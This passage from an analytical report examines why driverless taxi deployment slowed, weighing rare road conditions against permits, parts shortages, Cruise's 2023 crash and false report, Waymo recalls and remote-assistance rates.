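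Tesla then grew quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla vehicles on Texas's register of driverless vehicles in November, including 773 Cybercabs, compared with 1,321 for Waymo. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders, so the count reflects Tesla's production more than its service. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the Cybercab opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19. By mid-November it was still not allowed to drive late at night. Tesla also runs robotaxis in three other Texas cities, three Florida cities, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a supervisor rides in the car.

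The main federal inquiry into the Cybercab concerns the vehicle's design. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about why Tesla believes the car meets safety standards, including those on manual controls. Tesla replied on October 30, and its answers are confidential. If NHTSA rejects them, the Cybercab might have to stop driving even if it could handle every situation on the road.

China is a useful comparison because its companies answer to different regulators. Baidu said that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reached 250,000 paid rides a week that spring. If American permits were the main reason driverless taxis took so long, we would expect Baidu to have been years ahead. The growth of Baidu's fleet has also brought new problems, such as the mass stoppage in Wuhan.

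### How Cruise ended

Cruise is the clearest case of one crash ending a program. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

The technical failure fits the common argument well. Other cars very rarely throw a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, and Cruise may never have tested what its car would do next. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but the car should not have done so without having located the pedestrian. However, a simulator could easily have staged the situation once somebody had thought of it, and within weeks Cruise recalled its software to correct the behavior.

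The program ended for a different reason. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars and of initially not telling officials about the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. GM stopped paying for the robotaxi program the next month.

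Waymo's history suggests that the disclosure mattered a great deal. Rinehart describes how two Waymo cars crashed into the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Here too the software mishandled a strange situation, but Waymo recalled the software and kept operating. The comparison is imperfect because only Cruise's crash seriously injured someone. Still, a company can survive an unforeseen failure if regulators trust its account of what happened.

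The crash slowed both Cruise and the wider industry. By the end of 2023, Cruise had stopped operating in San Francisco, while Waymo continued.

### Delays that begin in the tail

Some of these causes are themselves partly due to rare conditions. One way to separate the two is to imagine a car that handled every rare situation as well as a careful person would, and ask which delays would remain. Volvo would still have to validate its brakes and steering. Aurora's parts would still be late, and California would still require two approvals.

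But the second approval would probably have come sooner without the San Francisco blackout one evening in December. The commission's other late question to Waymo, in May, was how it protects riders during major disruptions, a question Infobae traces to the blackout. The blackout can't explain the whole delay, because the commission's staff had already had the application for 93 days when they asked. Waymo answered in two weeks, and the approval took another 91 days. If the blackout accounted for half of the time after the question, it delayed the expansion by about seven weeks.

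Regulators have also reduced the area where Waymo can operate, most directly with California's ban on freeway driving. The DMV imposed that ban because of how the cars behaved in construction zones, even though a list of causes would put it under "permits".

Rare road conditions also add to staffing costs. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter in which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so Waymo needs more remote help as it drives more miles, including miles without passengers.

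The staffing needed for these stops looks manageable, however. There were about 1,760 stops a day. If each took an agent five minutes, six or seven agents on duty at any time could handle them. The count leaves out requests that a car makes without stopping, so the real workload is larger. Even so, these stops alone seem unlikely to prevent Waymo from growing.

An operator's caution is the hardest effect to measure. A company that delays a launch because it doesn't know what road conditions its cars will meet may never have a public failure, so outsiders would see only slow growth and might blame delays in permitting or manufacturing.

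### The case that rare conditions are the main brake

The best evidence for the common argument is the long wait before 2024. Companies that had money and factories, and that answered to different regulators, all missed their target dates. Waymo did open early in one small, sunny area, but it removed the driver from only half of that area. We would expect this if the cars drove well most of the time and the companies did not trust them the rest of the time.

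The problem also persisted as the service grew. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, as many as in the previous 22 months, and two more in November. Koopman told Business Insider that companies have to fix problems as fast as they find them, and that with floods and construction zones "they haven't been able to fix them."

On this view, rare conditions are mostly behind the other causes too. Investors left because the last few percent took too long. California asked more questions because of the blackout, and it closed the freeways because the June repair had failed. The 2026 slowdown came in the same year as the freeway suspensions. Remote agents are needed because the cars can't handle everything themselves.

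### The case that other causes matter more

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, although no one had solved the problem of rare road conditions. If those conditions were the main limit on deployment, growth on that scale should have been impossible or should have led to many more serious crashes, but neither happened. Recalls came about three times as often as before, but the fleet was more than five times as large. A Waymo spokesperson says the rate of edge cases is falling as the company expands, though Waymo has published no figures to support this.

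Many of the failures also happened in situations that are not rare. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that some of them are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Festival crowds are normal on weekends in big cities. Pedestrians outside crosswalks, like the one in 2018, and merges like those the Teslas could not make are also normal. These failures held companies back, but spending more years searching the roads for strange events would not have been the way to fix them.

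Another explanation for the early delay is that the cars of 2015 to 2020 were much worse at driving than later ones. A company whose cars can't yet handle ordinary traffic has to wait for better software, however often rare conditions occur.

For 2026, the dates suggest that causes other than rare conditions mostly explain the slow deployment. The commission's review kept Waymo from charging for rides across much of California until August. Waabi says it is waiting for Volvo, and Aurora was short of parts. Waymo had about half the cars it had expected and was using them less fully. By comparison, the first freeway pause reduced Waymo's California rides by at most about 13 percent from the April peak, and the company kept opening in new cities during the pause.
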